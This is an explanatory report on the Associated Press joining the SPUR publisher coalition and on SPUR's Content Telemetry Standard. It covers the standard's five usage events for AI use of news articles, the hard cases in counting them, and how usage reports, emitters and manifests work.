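# The Associated Press, the SPUR coalition and the standard for reporting how AI systems use news

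## What the Associated Press joined, and why publishers want usage reports

The Associated Press (AP) is a US news agency that gathers news worldwide and licenses its text, photographs and video for other organisations to publish. In July 2026 it became the first US founding member of SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a non-profit coalition of news publishers that wants common rules for how AI companies use journalism. SPUR's main work so far is the Content Telemetry Standard, a common format in which AI companies would report each use of an article to its publisher, though SPUR cannot make them use it. Telemetry is data that a system automatically sends out about what it is doing. SPUR published a draft on 12 June and, as Granger reported in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* (2026), released the standard itself on 2 October.

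InPublishing's *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member* quotes two executives on AP's joining, neither of whom discussed telemetry. Daisy Veerasingham, AP's president and chief executive, called for a shared commitment from news organisations, brands and technology platforms to keep public information factual and to see intellectual property "properly valued and protected". Gert Ysebaert, chief executive of the European newspaper group Mediahuis, which had joined SPUR earlier, called AP's arrival "an important milestone" and expected AP's experience as a licensor to strengthen the work on shared standards.

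Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* gives a more practical account of AP's importance. Licensing is most of AP's business, so AP brings long experience of valuing news, licensing it and enforcing the terms. It also sells directly to AI developers, most recently to Apple, as The Associated Press' *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026) announced in December.

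Sources differ on whether AP joined in June or July. InPublishing's undated notice implies June, because it describes SPUR's expansion at a congress in Marseille, held on 3 June, as "earlier this month". SPUR gave July in its first update to all members, as summarised by the Independent Media Association, a member of the coalition. July is the more reliable date because it comes from the coalition's own later record.

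### Training, retrieval and stored copies

AI companies use news articles to train models, and once a model is in use, they also fetch articles to answer people's questions. To train a model, a company collects an enormous amount of text, including news stories, and adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts that text well. A typical story has only a faint influence on those numbers, and even the company would struggle to work out how much one story contributed to one answer.

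Retrieval, or fetching, happens when someone asks a chatbot or an AI search engine a question. A model that finished training in the spring has no information about an autumn election, so the system searches for relevant pages, fetches the text of several and loads it into the context window, the text the model works from when it writes its answer. Engineers call this loading step grounding. The link between article and answer is much easier to trace here than in training, because the system handles each article as a separate item with its own address.

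In the SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions*, the publishers object to both practices where AI developers neither ask nor pay, and to fine-tuning, a shorter extra round of training. The standard concentrates on the steps between retrieving an article and a user reading it. An AI system would report when it retrieved an article, grounded an answer in it, cited it or showed it to the user, and when the user engaged with it, for example by clicking a link.

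Publishers worry about that path because an answer can take the place of a visit. Someone who learns the election result from a chatbot has little reason to open the newspaper's page, where the publisher would have shown an advertisement or offered a subscription. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, cites figures from the Reuters Institute and the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. Search engines were adding AI answers during those months, so the answers are a likely cause, but the figure doesn't separate their effect from other changes in search or in readers' habits. It also doesn't show which articles the answers drew on.

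### What a publisher's server log leaves out

A publisher now sees mostly its own side of this process. AI companies collect pages with crawlers, programs that visit websites automatically and copy what they find. When a crawler requests a page, the publisher's server logs the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the crawler's self-reported name. The log doesn't record what happens after the server sends the page, so the publisher cannot tell from the log alone whether the company used the article for training, grounded an answer in it, showed a paragraph of it to a reader or threw it away.

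Stored copies widen the gap between how often a company fetches an article and how often it uses it. After one fetch, a company can keep a copy in a cache and reuse it without returning to the publisher's site. In a hypothetical case, one company's crawler fetches a story about a flood once, and its chatbot uses the stored copy in 20,000 answers that day. A rival's crawler fetches the same story 200 times to check for updates, but its chatbot never uses it. The publisher's log shows one fetch by the first company and 200 by the rival, so a flat charge per fetch would bill the rival 200 times as much, even though only the first company used the story in answers.

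David Buttle, a media consultant and co-founder of SPUR, made this argument at the Marseille congress in June. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*, Buttle wanted usage to be "the fundamental unit of value in the market", much as advertisers count impressions, the times an advertisement appears on a screen. He said that AI companies were making more use of caches, and warned that publishers who counted scrapes would probably lose money, as they had in search and social media. He gave no figure for the growth of caches, but the case for counting use requires only that a single fetch can serve many answers. Publishers do have an interest in the outcome, because a count of uses will be far higher than a count of fetches where companies reuse copies heavily.

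The log can also fail to show the AI company at all. Some firms run scraping and grounding services that collect web pages and pass the text to AI developers, so the publisher sees at most the service's visit, not the developer it supplies. Alex Springer told Digiday that companies can get material quickly with free credits from services such as Exa or Parallel, while negotiating permission for it takes considerably longer, according to *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Other crawlers hide their identity. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 300 publishers asked US lawmakers in September 2026 to ban these "stealth" bots.

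So the AI company or an intermediary holds any record of what happened after the fetch. Without that record, a publisher has trouble deciding whether a licence is worth signing or what to ask for it, and after signing has little way to tell whether the other side is keeping to the terms. Publishers can't fill this gap by improving their own logs.

### How SPUR began and what it set out to do

In June 2025, about eight months before the coalition launched, Financial Times chief executive Jon Slade told a media conference that the industry could use "a kind of NATO for news". He complained that each publisher was spending more every year "in just trying to hold stuff back", and doing so alone. Five UK organisations took up the suggestion: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*,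 reported the launch on 26 February 2026.

SPUR launched publicly at the end of February, according to Press Gazette's report from that day and SPUR's own June announcement. Some accounts, including Digiday's and SPUR's *Mediahuis joins as founding member*, put the launch in March. *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review column dated 5 March, places SPUR's formation "this week", which may help to explain the later date. Digiday also mistakenly lists The Times of London among the founders instead of the Telegraph, whose chief executive, Anna Jones, signed the founding letter.

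The letter, which InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* prints in full, invited media leaders around the world to join and set out six aims. Most concern how a market would work: shared standards for the use of journalism, less friction in licensing, channels through which AI developers can get high-value content with the rights already cleared, and a review of existing infrastructure. The founders also wanted to find gaps in the technical tools that protect intellectual property and to support new ones. The last aim was "transparent, scalable use of journalistic content". The letter does not mention telemetry by name, but telemetry became the coalition's first large project within a few months. SPUR has since also run exercises to test publishers' defences against scrapers.

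The five signatories wanted transparency because, they argued, unpaid copying weakens the economic model behind journalism, and people may lose trust in both the news and AI tools when nobody can see how those tools produce their answers. Usage reports mainly address the economic argument. Readers don't see a report sent to a publisher, so they would benefit only if the publisher or the AI company acted on it, for instance by correcting a misattributed story.

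SPUR does not sell rights. The coalition says in its FAQ that it "is not a collective licensing organisation" and that its members keep full control of their own commercial relationships. A collective licensing organisation, such as a society that collects royalties for songwriters, grants licences on behalf of many owners at once. SPUR does not set prices either, though at its launch it planned to form a view on which pricing structures work best, such as payment per crawl or per answer.

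This suited founders in different positions. At the launch, the Guardian and the Financial Times both had deals with OpenAI and Google, while the BBC and the Telegraph had no AI licences. Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, told the Marseille congress that collective licensing "will minimise the outcome" and that the founders could get deals by themselves. He did not explain the first claim further, but a publisher with a strong brand might well expect a better price alone than as part of a bundle. Adopting SPUR's standard therefore gives an AI company no right to use the publishers' content, and the company would still have to negotiate with each publisher or go through a marketplace.

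### Members, money and the board

Organisations can join SPUR in four classes. Founding members pay higher fees and sit on the board. Standard members are mostly large publishers and broadcasters, such as Canada's Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada, Ringier in Switzerland and Bonnier News in the Nordic countries. Associate members pay a nominal fee and are either small or want to show support without a full commitment; examples are Times Higher Education and New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ. Trade bodies that represent publishers join as affiliates. "Founding member" is partly a rank, so AP could become a founding member more than four months after the launch.

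SPUR takes money only from its members. The founders paid for everything at first, and it has since added membership fees. At the time of its first update, sent after the public consultation on the draft standard closed in July, SPUR was close to settling its legal framework but was not yet a legal entity. It had also held talks with AI developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

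Membership grew in a few large steps during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who joined | Total members |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Launch with the BBC, Financial Times, Guardian, Sky News and Telegraph | 5 |
| Spring | Mediahuis | 6 |
| 3 June | 30 organisations, at the World News Media Congress in Marseille | 36 |
| July | The Associated Press | almost 60 by SPUR's first member update |
| By 31 August | European Alliance of News Agencies | no figure |
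| 12 October | More than 40 organisations, among them The New York Times, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and The Economist | more than 80 |
| By 18 November | DMGT, owner of the Daily Mail, joins the board | no figure |

The June date comes from AOP's *The SPUR Coalition welcomes 30 new members in a major international expansion* (2026), a copy of SPUR's announcement on the site of the UK's Association of Online Publishers. Eighteen of the thirty new members were publishers or broadcasters, and twelve were trade bodies. The October intake was more varied and included The Atlantic, the Japanese newspaper publishers' association, a think tank and the local news site Blog Preston, according to Granger (2026), in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*.

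The totals are hard to compare. Almost 60 members in late summer plus more than 40 new ones in October would make about 100, but The Straits Times and Stanciuc both give more than 80. SPUR had probably already counted some of the organisations in the October announcement. Members also vary in size. The Independent Community News Network, which has 120 small publishers, is one member. EANA's *European Alliance of News Agencies Joins the SPUR Coalition as Affiliate Member* (2026) announced the affiliation of an alliance of 33 agencies. Those agencies get a discount on SPUR membership, which suggests that they do not become members automatically through the alliance. The count of more than 80 is a fair measure of interest in SPUR but gives little idea of how much of the world's news its members produce.

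The New York Times joined SPUR with lawsuits under way against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, and the AI search company Perplexity, filed two years later. It also has a licensing agreement with Amazon. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, who leads the newspaper's strategic partnerships, as wanting standards that are "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". The article also discloses that Press Gazette, the trade paper that has followed the coalition most closely, joined as an associate member in the same round. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, questioned in June how SPUR could be useful to a newspaper that already has its own deals.

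Sources conflict on the status of the French group CMA Media. SPUR announced in June that the company was joining as a founding member "at board level", its FAQ lists the company as a founder, and Tobitt still counted it as one in October. But the list of founders at the end of the same June announcement omits CMA Media, as does the notice of AP's accession. The company is also missing from the November board list that Owen (2026) quotes from Press Gazette in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*. The direct announcement is stronger evidence than an omission, so CMA Media did join as a founding member, but it is uncertain whether it held a board seat in November. The eight organisations on the November list are the five original founders, DMGT, Mediahuis and AP. Six of them are British, and AP is the only one from the United States.

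## What counts as a use of an article

Version 1.0 of the Content Telemetry Standard divides an AI system's use of an article into five usage events: retrieved, grounded, cited, presented and engaged. One article can go through several of them in a single answer. When SPUR announced the release, it explained only the term "grounded", which describes content "used as the underlying evidence or reference for an AI answer" (quoted in Sweeting, 2026, *Controlling the Machines*).

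Fuller definitions come from accounts of the June draft and from OpenAttribution, a not-for-profit standards body that publishes its own telemetry specification. OpenAttribution's five events have the same names as those in SPUR's draft, and the two specifications share much of their technical vocabulary, so they are probably related. OpenAttribution's wording doesn't bind SPUR, but it describes what should trigger each event, so it is useful evidence of how engineers understand them.

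### The five events

A system retrieves an article when it fetches the text. Under the rule in OpenAttribution's developer guide, *Agent integration*, an agent (an AI system that works through a task in steps, such as searching, reading and answering) reports every page it reads, whether or not it uses the page. Seeing a headline in search results presumably would not count, because the system hasn't fetched the article.

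Grounding happens when the system loads the article into its context window. Tobitt (2026) described the draft this way in *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content*, and Abu-Fadel describes version 1.0 the same way. Suppose someone asks about tomorrow's train strike, and the system fetches two stories, one from this morning and one about a strike last year. A ranking program drops the old story before it reaches the model. The system has retrieved both stories but grounded its answer only in this morning's.

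The answer might then give the strike's start time without saying where the time came from. In that case the story has a grounded event but no cited event. In Digiday's account of the draft, a citation needs an explicit credit or a link back to the article. OpenAttribution's developer guide describes citing more loosely, as using the content in a response, and lists four types: direct quotation, paraphrase, reference and contradiction. Taken literally, that description would make an uncredited paraphrase a citation. Digiday's narrower definition has better support, because Tobitt also wrote of content "being explicitly referenced", and OpenAttribution says elsewhere that an article can shape every response in a conversation without ever being credited. Because the guide's list includes contradiction, an answer that names an article in order to disagree with it still cites it.

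A story is "presented", or "displayed" in the June draft, when the user sees its content. If the answer says "according to the Guardian", the system has cited the story. If it also shows a card with the headline and two sentences from the story, the system has presented it. Sources disagree about how much the user must see. Digiday's version requires parts of the content to appear in the response, while Tobitt's also covers a user seeing the content "via a reference". OpenAttribution's *Glossary* mentions a card or sidebar, and its developer guide adds source lists and inline citations. Under the broadest version, nearly every visible citation is also a presentation, so the two counts would give a publisher almost the same information.

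"Engaged" means that the user does something with what the system has shown. The draft covered clicking, copying, sharing and directing an AI agent to act, according to Tobitt. An example of the last is a user who reads part of a restaurant review in an answer and then tells the assistant to book a table. OpenAttribution lists clicking, copying, sharing and expanding a preview. Digiday adds time spent reading, which is much harder to define because most people who see an excerpt spend some time on it. A developer would need a minimum number of seconds to separate engagement from presentation, and none of these definitions gives one.

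### One answer, counted article by article

To answer one question, a system might fetch 30 articles, load three into its context window, cite one and show an excerpt from it that nobody clicks. The first two numbers come from OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content*, which gives them as an illustration rather than a measurement.

| Articles | Retrieved | Grounded | Cited | Presented | Engaged | All events |
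|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 fetched but not loaded | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 2 loaded but not cited | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 loaded, cited and shown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 35 |

The total of 35 is a poor measure of use because it counts the cited article four times. The separate columns are more informative. If 30 different publishers own the articles and the system fetched them all live, each publisher's server log shows the same single visit. If the five events were reported separately, 27 publishers could see that the system fetched their article but didn't draw on it, two could see that it drew on their work without credit, and one could see that its article received a credit and an excerpt but no reader.

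That depends on the AI company reporting all five events. The June compliance rules in the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* accept an emitter at any conformance level, so a company that reports only retrieval can comply. It would send only 30 retrieved events for this answer. A missing grounded event could then mean either that the system left the article out or that the company doesn't report grounding, so a publisher would need to know the company's level to interpret it. A licence can set a minimum conformance level.

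### How much AI systems read without citing

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, a 2025 paper by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, tried to measure from the outside the gap between what AI models read and what they cite. It analysed about 14,000 conversations with models that could search the web, taken from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages for each question and cited three or four. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. When the researchers compared models on identical questions, each additional relevant page a model visited added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, or roughly two to five for every ten pages.

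These figures are for models that have since been replaced, and a page "visited" in the study could be either a retrieved or a grounded page in SPUR's terms. Still, the range on identical questions shows that the gap depends heavily on how a company builds its search system. The gap was small for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed to what OpenAI chose to disclose in its logs, not to better crediting. Outside researchers can count only the reading that a company discloses, so Strauss and colleagues recommended standardised telemetry about a year before SPUR published its draft.

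Other studies have checked whether a cited page supports the sentence attached to it. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31% of the answers.

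None of SPUR's events depends on whether a citation is correct. If a system takes a fact from one newspaper and links to another, the second newspaper gets the cited event and the first gets only a grounded event. Cited events therefore show a publisher how often AI systems name it, but not how often they represent its reporting correctly. Citations alone would also be a poor measure of how much AI systems use articles. If Sonar's developer had reported only citations, publishers would have learned about fewer than half of the relevant pages Sonar visited.

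### Hard cases

The standard was written largely for cases where an AI system stores a copy of an article and uses it in, say, a thousand answers. OpenAttribution's position is that an article cached for days still produces a grounded event in every session it influences, a session being one conversation or task. The publisher therefore learns about uses that involve no request to its server.

The number of retrieved events is less certain. Ulrike Langer, a journalist who covers media innovation, interviewed SPUR's David Buttle about the draft in July and wrote that a retrieved event occurs whether the text comes from the publisher's site or from a cached copy, so a thousand uses of the copy would be a thousand retrievals. OpenAttribution's technical reference defines the event as content "fetched from source", which could mean one retrieval followed by a thousand groundings, although OpenAttribution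 elsewhere includes content that an agent pulls from an index or another store. Langer's account is closer to SPUR and is the better guide. If it is right, the number of retrieved events should differ from the number of visits in the publisher's log, and the difference does not prove misreporting.

The count also depends on the unit used. A thousand answers might come from 1,000 people asking one question each or from 200 people asking five each. An article that the system loads for the first question often stays in the context window for the other four. OpenAttribution ties grounding to the session, so there would probably be 1,000 grounded events in the first case and 200 in the second. A company that reloaded the article for every question could report 1,000 in both cases. SPUR's announcement doesn't say which unit version 1.0 uses.

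Suppose a system loads five articles, including one about a flood, and nothing in its answer recognisably comes from the flood article. If grounding means loading an article, then grounding has occurred. If it means that the article is "the underlying evidence" for the answer, as SPUR puts it, then perhaps it has not. OpenAttribution's writing contains both ideas, since it defines grounding as loading and then calls it the boundary that captures "what actually influenced the response".

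COUNTER, whose rules scholarly publishers and libraries use to count how often people read journals and books, has chosen a stricter test. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy* (2026), COUNTER's work up to June counted only content that a system incorporates into the final answer, not content that it merely retrieved or considered. In the example of 30 articles, this test would give one to three uses, depending on whether material from the two uncited articles reached the answer. In October, Mellins-Cohen's *AI best practice phase two* (2026) announced that COUNTER had updated its guidance on generative and agentic AI.

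A good practical reason to count loads is that a program loads an article at a definite moment and can record it. Influence is hard to establish because a model produces each word from everything in its context window at once. The flood story may have confirmed a death toll that the answer credits to another paper, or led the model to drop a doubtful claim. To test for influence, a developer could generate the answer again without the story and compare the two versions, but this requires an extra answer for each article, and a model's wording varies between runs even with the same articles.

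Counting loads also inflates the figures for cautious systems. A system that loads 20 articles and relies on two produces ten times as many grounded events as one that loads only those two, although readers get much the same answer. COUNTER's test is closer to what most people would call use, but SPUR's is easier to apply consistently, which probably matters more in a report that must be produced automatically millions of times a day.

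Two cases remain unsettled. In some systems, the model reads each article to decide whether it is relevant. An article that the model reads and rejects has been in a context window but never informed the answer, so it counts as a use on a literal reading but not on a purposive one. Many systems also split articles into passages and load only the best few. It seems reasonable to count a passage as a use of the article, but one grounded event could then represent two sentences or a 5,000-word investigation. Scholarly publishers have the same difficulty, and the workshop described by The Scholarly Kitchen called for measurement below the level of the article or chapter. OpenAttribution addresses this by letting an agent report how much text it loaded.

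**A fact the model already knew.** If someone asks which party won an election in 2019, a model may answer from its training without searching. Under the definitions, there is no event because the system has fetched nothing, even if the model originally learned the result from a newspaper. This is common in the LMArena conversations, where Gemini gave 34% of its responses and GPT-4o 24% without explicitly fetching online content. If the system does search and load an article that only repeats what the model knew, the article still gets its retrieved and grounded events. Two users could therefore read the same sentence, with a newspaper recorded as a source for only one of them.

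If a newspaper publishes an investigation, a blog summarises it, and an AI system loads the blog's page, the report goes to the blog rather than the newspaper. Under the definitions, events attach to the address of the page that the system handled.

They are much less clear when the AI company makes the summary. A company could process an article once, store a 100-word digest, load the digest into later answers, and argue that it never loaded the article again. Since SPUR wants to count uses of stored copies, the better reading is that a digest made from one article is a form of that article's content. Otherwise a developer could avoid most grounded events by shortening everything before storing it. This reading is an inference from the standard's purpose, because SPUR's announcement has no rule on this.

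A milder version of the problem arises when agents work in teams. Suppose one agent reads ten articles and passes a page of notes to a second agent, which writes the answer. The first agent has clearly loaded the articles into its context window, so it should report grounding for all ten. It is an open question whether the second agent, which saw only the notes, should report them too, since the same work would then appear twice.

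**An AI system may cite a page it never loaded.** Models sometimes recall an address from training or take one from a list of search results without opening it. Each of these definitions bases a citation on what appears in the answer, and none requires earlier grounding. The record would therefore probably contain a cited event with no retrieved or grounded event before it. From this, the publisher could learn that an AI system was sending readers to a page it hadn't loaded. If the model invents an address where no article exists, no publisher has any content to report on.

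A system can answer from the headline and two-line extract in a search engine's results without fetching the page. Some of the publisher's words have still entered the context window. On a plain reading this is grounding without retrieval, but a developer could equally say that the extract isn't the article.

A bank might run an agent every night, with no human present, to read 500 news stories and flag companies that look likely to default. OpenAttribution allows for this, because either a user or an agent can start a session. Retrieved and grounded events apply as they do for a chatbot, and a cited event applies if the agent's output refers to a story. A presentation event requires a user who sees something, and OpenAttribution makes it optional for agents with no display. An engagement event requires a user who acts. The bank's agent could therefore depend on news more heavily than any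 human reader and never produce a presentation or engagement event.

The difficulty arises when a person reads the agent's report later, such as an analyst who opens it in the morning, sees an excerpt from a story and clicks the link. Under the wording, both the presentation of the excerpt and the click count as uses. But the agent's session has ended by then, and the analyst may be reading the report in an email that the AI company doesn't control. OpenAttribution partly addresses this with a token that an agent can attach to a link, which connects a later click to the session in which the agent cited the story. The token doesn't help when the analyst reads the excerpt without clicking.

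### Why training falls outside the five events

SPUR objects to unpaid training as well as unpaid grounding, but the standard has no event for training. Four of the five events describe a step in producing or reading a particular answer. Training happens before anyone asks the question, and the model doesn't later open and load a particular article from its training data, as a grounded event requires. The same is true of fine-tuning.

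The standard might still record the crawl that precedes training. OpenAttribution lets a publisher's server report a retrieved event for any AI bot it recognises, including crawlers that collect training data. But the event wouldn't show why the bot visited, and the standard wouldn't record what the developer did with the text afterwards. A publisher that sees retrieved events but no grounded ones therefore can't conclude that the company didn't use its work.

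Developers could report training in another way, for example by listing the articles in a training set once, when they release a model. OpenAttribution's *Specifications* go a short way towards this with a separate format in which the maker of an agent declares who it is and what licences it holds, with an optional entry for the origin of the training data. Because the declaration covers a whole model, a publisher could learn from it that its archive was in the training data, but not how often the archive affected an answer.

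The omission follows from what engineers can observe, but it affects which journalism the record captures. Breaking news reaches users mainly through retrieval, while older reporting, explanatory articles and archives are more likely to reach them through what a model learned in training. The five events should therefore capture a news agency's report on this morning's earthquake much better than its coverage of an earthquake in 2011.

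### What changed between the June draft and version 1.0

OpenAttribution's older list of core content events had only retrieval, citation and engagement, with other entries for purchases and for the start and end of a conversational turn. According to OpenAttribution's *Changelog* (2026), grounding became a full stage in May, a month before SPUR's draft appeared with all five stages. Without a grounding event, an AI system that used a stored copy of an article without crediting it would have recorded at most a retrieved event, which doesn't show whether the article was used in an answer.

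SPUR kept the five events after the consultation, which it extended from 10 July to 24 July. Abu-Fadel reported that one of the main changes was support for images, video and audio alongside text. Under OpenAttribution's developer guide, an agent could already mark content as one of these types, so the change brought SPUR's standard into line with existing practice. The change matters particularly to AP because of its photographs and video. An AI system that shows an AP photograph beside an answer can now report it in the same format as an article, even if it never uses the accompanying story.

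The change from "displayed" to "presented" fits the wider range of media. A voice assistant that reads two sentences of a news story aloud presents the story without displaying it. SPUR's announcement gave no reason for the new word, so this explanation is an inference. Some boundaries are also harder to draw for media other than text. If a system loads only a video's transcript, or only a few still frames, it is debatable whether it has grounded its answer in the video or in something derived from it.

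SPUR also made the standard easier to combine with C2PA, a technical standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin and later edits. Photographs often circulate without the page they first appeared on, so a web address may identify them poorly. A signed record inside the file could help show whose photograph an AI system used. ima.press' *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards* also mentions changes that mainly concern the reports rather than the events, including stronger privacy protections and less dependence on any one vendor's technology.

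## How a usage report is built and sent

A usage report is a short block of data that an emitter sends over the internet when one of the five events happens. Abu-Fadel reported that SPUR published version 1.0 of the format on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The individual fields are explained most fully in earlier drafts, namely OpenAttribution's documentation, most of it from May 2026 or earlier, and SPUR's profile from June. This section uses the drafts' names for fields, files and levels, some of which may have changed in version 1.0, as "displayed" did when it became "presented".

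### OpenAttribution and SPUR

SPUR and OpenAttribution are separate organisations that build on the same technical format. Each maintains a profile, which adds requirements for one group of users without changing the format itself. SPUR's profile serves publishers, and OpenAttribution's *Commerce Profile* serves online shopping. Both apply to Content Telemetry v0.1, the draft of SPUR's standard. Alex Springer, who is SPUR's technical lead and maintains its profile, also announced OpenAttribution's launch in *An open standard for AI content attribution*.

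OpenAttribution had a public draft by March 2026, according to its changelog, about three months before SPUR published its own. SPUR's standard therefore probably grew out of OpenAttribution's, although neither organisation explains how in its documents. OpenAttribution's documentation is good evidence of how SPUR's June draft worked, but weaker evidence about version 1.0, because SPUR revised the draft after the public consultation.

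OpenAttribution gives each member one vote, and a technical committee separate from its board controls the specification. The first supporters Springer listed include Awin, CJ and Rakuten Advertising. These companies run affiliate programmes, in which a shop pays a website commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. This helps explain why OpenAttribution's reports can include the value of a purchase. A newspaper could use purchase values for its headphone reviews but has little use for them in court reporting.

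### One question, step by step

Suppose someone types into a chatbot: "I work nights at the Eastmere bottling plant and my manager fakes the safety checks. Can he fire me for reporting it?" The chatbot finds a newspaper story about a court ruling on whistleblowers and bases its answer on that story.

Before fetching the story, the AI system looks up the address for reports in the newspaper's manifest, a small file at a fixed place on the newspaper's domain. The system then opens a session with the service that receives the reports. In its opening message, the system can give its name and indicate whether a user or an agent started the conversation. The service replies with a session identifier, which the system attaches to later events from the same conversation.

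As the system works, it records the story's retrieved, grounded and cited events, then any presented or engaged events. It then closes the session and can report an outcome. OpenAttribution's developer guide lists "browse" for someone who only reads the answer, "conversion" for someone who buys something or signs up, and "abandonment" for someone who leaves partway through.

Under the same guide, a developer can send events as they happen or upload a whole session afterwards. The SPUR Coalition's stricter June rules require the emitter to deliver each event separately and in real time, to an address the publisher chooses.

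Two of the events from the worker's conversation might look like this. The values are invented, and real identifiers are much longer.

| Field in the draft | Retrieved event | Cited event | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| session_id | S-4471 | S-4471 | The conversation |
| id | E-1 | E-3 | This particular event |
| type | content_retrieved | content_cited | Which usage event happened |
| timestamp | 14 October 2026, 21:40:02 | 14 October 2026, 21:40:09 | When it happened |
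| source_role | agent | agent | The kind of emitter, here the AI system |
| content_url | The court story's address | The court story's address | Which article |
| content_telemetry_id | F-9083 | Left out | One particular fetch of the article |
| citation_type | Not applicable | paraphrase | How the answer used the story |
| excerpt_tokens | Not applicable | 60 | The length of the excerpt |
| position | Not applicable | primary | The story's importance to the answer |
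| content_hash | Not applicable | 7c1e… | A code calculated from the story's text |

Digiday's account of SPUR's draft confirms that a report gives the event, the time and the piece of content. The evidence for the other fields in the table comes only from OpenAttribution's drafts.

The last four fields are optional details of a citation. A token is a word or part of a word, so 60 tokens is two or three sentences. The AI company decides whether a story was "primary", "supporting" or only "mentioned". OpenAttribution's guide gives no test for choosing between them, so two companies could describe the same use differently.

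OpenAttribution suggests using the content hash to settle disputes. Changing even a comma in a text changes its hash. Newspapers often update stories during the day, so a newspaper could use the hash to find out which version the chatbot had read. The newspaper would need to have kept every version and to calculate the hash from the same text as the AI system. If the system removed menus and advertisements before calculating the hash and the newspaper didn't, the hashes would not match.

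### What the publisher can read

A publisher has to register its domain before it can read its reports. OpenAttribution lets publishers do this themselves but approves AI companies and marketplaces one by one. The newspaper then reads its reports with a digital key that works only for domains it has shown it controls. According to OpenAttribution's technical reference, the newspaper can see totals for each type of event and each AI system, a list of individual events, and figures for each article. It can also let another company, such as an analytics firm, read the data on its behalf, and only the newspaper can withdraw that permission.

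Publishers' data needs to be kept apart because one answer often draws on several publishers. If the chatbot had also loaded a rival newspaper's story, the full session would show each newspaper what the other had contributed. The SPUR Coalition's profile therefore routes reports from AI systems through a "telemetry consumer", an intermediary that shows each publisher only its own events. The intermediary would still hold the combined record and could use it to work out which publishers an AI company relied on most. Competing AI companies and publishers would value that information, so they would need to trust whoever ran the service.

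OpenAttribution's draft makes one exception to this separation. When a user follows a link that carries a session token, the destination website or its advertising network can use the token to look up other articles from the session. In the example, a bookshop that the worker reached from the chatbot could find out that the answer had cited the court story. The lookup works only if both the AI company and the publisher of the cited article have turned it on, and it is off by default for both.

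### The four kinds of emitter

The drafts list four kinds of emitter: the AI system ("agent"), the publisher's own server ("origin"), a delivery network ("edge") and a content marketplace or licensed archive ("index").

A delivery network such as Cloudflare or Fastly keeps copies of a publisher's pages on computers around the world and answers many requests itself, so it detects visits that never reach the publisher's server. Both the network and the server can report that a bot fetched a page without the AI company's help. OpenAttribution launched with a tool for Cloudflare that detects AI bots and reports only which bot came and which page it requested, as Springer described. Reports like these put server log data into a common format, which makes it easier to compare and combine. But like the log, they don't show what happens after a bot fetches a page, and they miss bots that disguise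 themselves.

A marketplace sells AI companies access to articles from many publishers. It can report which article it supplied and on what licence terms, but it doesn't see what the AI system does with it. A licensed archive may hold an article at the archive's own address. OpenAttribution therefore asks archives to report the article's original identifier, so that the use counts towards the original publisher's total.

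Only the AI system can report that it loaded an article, cited it or showed it to the user. SPUR is developing software to make these reports, so that AI companies would not have to build all of it themselves, according to the announcement that Sweeting quotes.

When several emitters report events, the same fetch can appear more than once. OpenAttribution's technical reference includes an invented summary for a product-review site with 9,100 events from a delivery network and 5,620 from AI systems, or 14,720 in total. If an AI system and the network both reported some of the same fetches, that total would be too high unless the service had already merged the duplicates.

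The drafts use the content_telemetry_id to identify duplicate reports. When the AI system requests the court story, it creates this random identifier and puts it in a header, a line of technical information sent with the request. The identifier contains nothing about the worker. The delivery network copies it into its report and the AI system includes it in its retrieved event, so the receiving service can recognise that both describe the same fetch. Matched reports are also stronger evidence than either alone.

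OpenAttribution's guide makes the header optional. Without it, the service would have to guess from the address and time whether two reports belong together, which would be unreliable when hundreds of bots fetch a breaking story in the same minute. A match is impossible when the chatbot uses a stored copy, because no new request reaches the publisher's side. When a scraping service fetches the page for the AI company, the identifier is useful only if that scraping service passes it on with the text.

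### Manifests and conformance levels

A manifest is a file that identifies the organisation behind a domain. According to OpenAttribution's glossary, it gives the organisation's name and role, links to its contact details and policies, and may contain signing keys that a recipient can use to check who sent a message. AI companies can also publish manifests, and a session can link to one so that a newspaper can look up who operates the system named in a report. In May, OpenAttribution merged its separate specification for identifying AI agents into its telemetry specification.

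A newspaper can use its manifest to say where reports should go, but it has to set the required level of detail in a licence.

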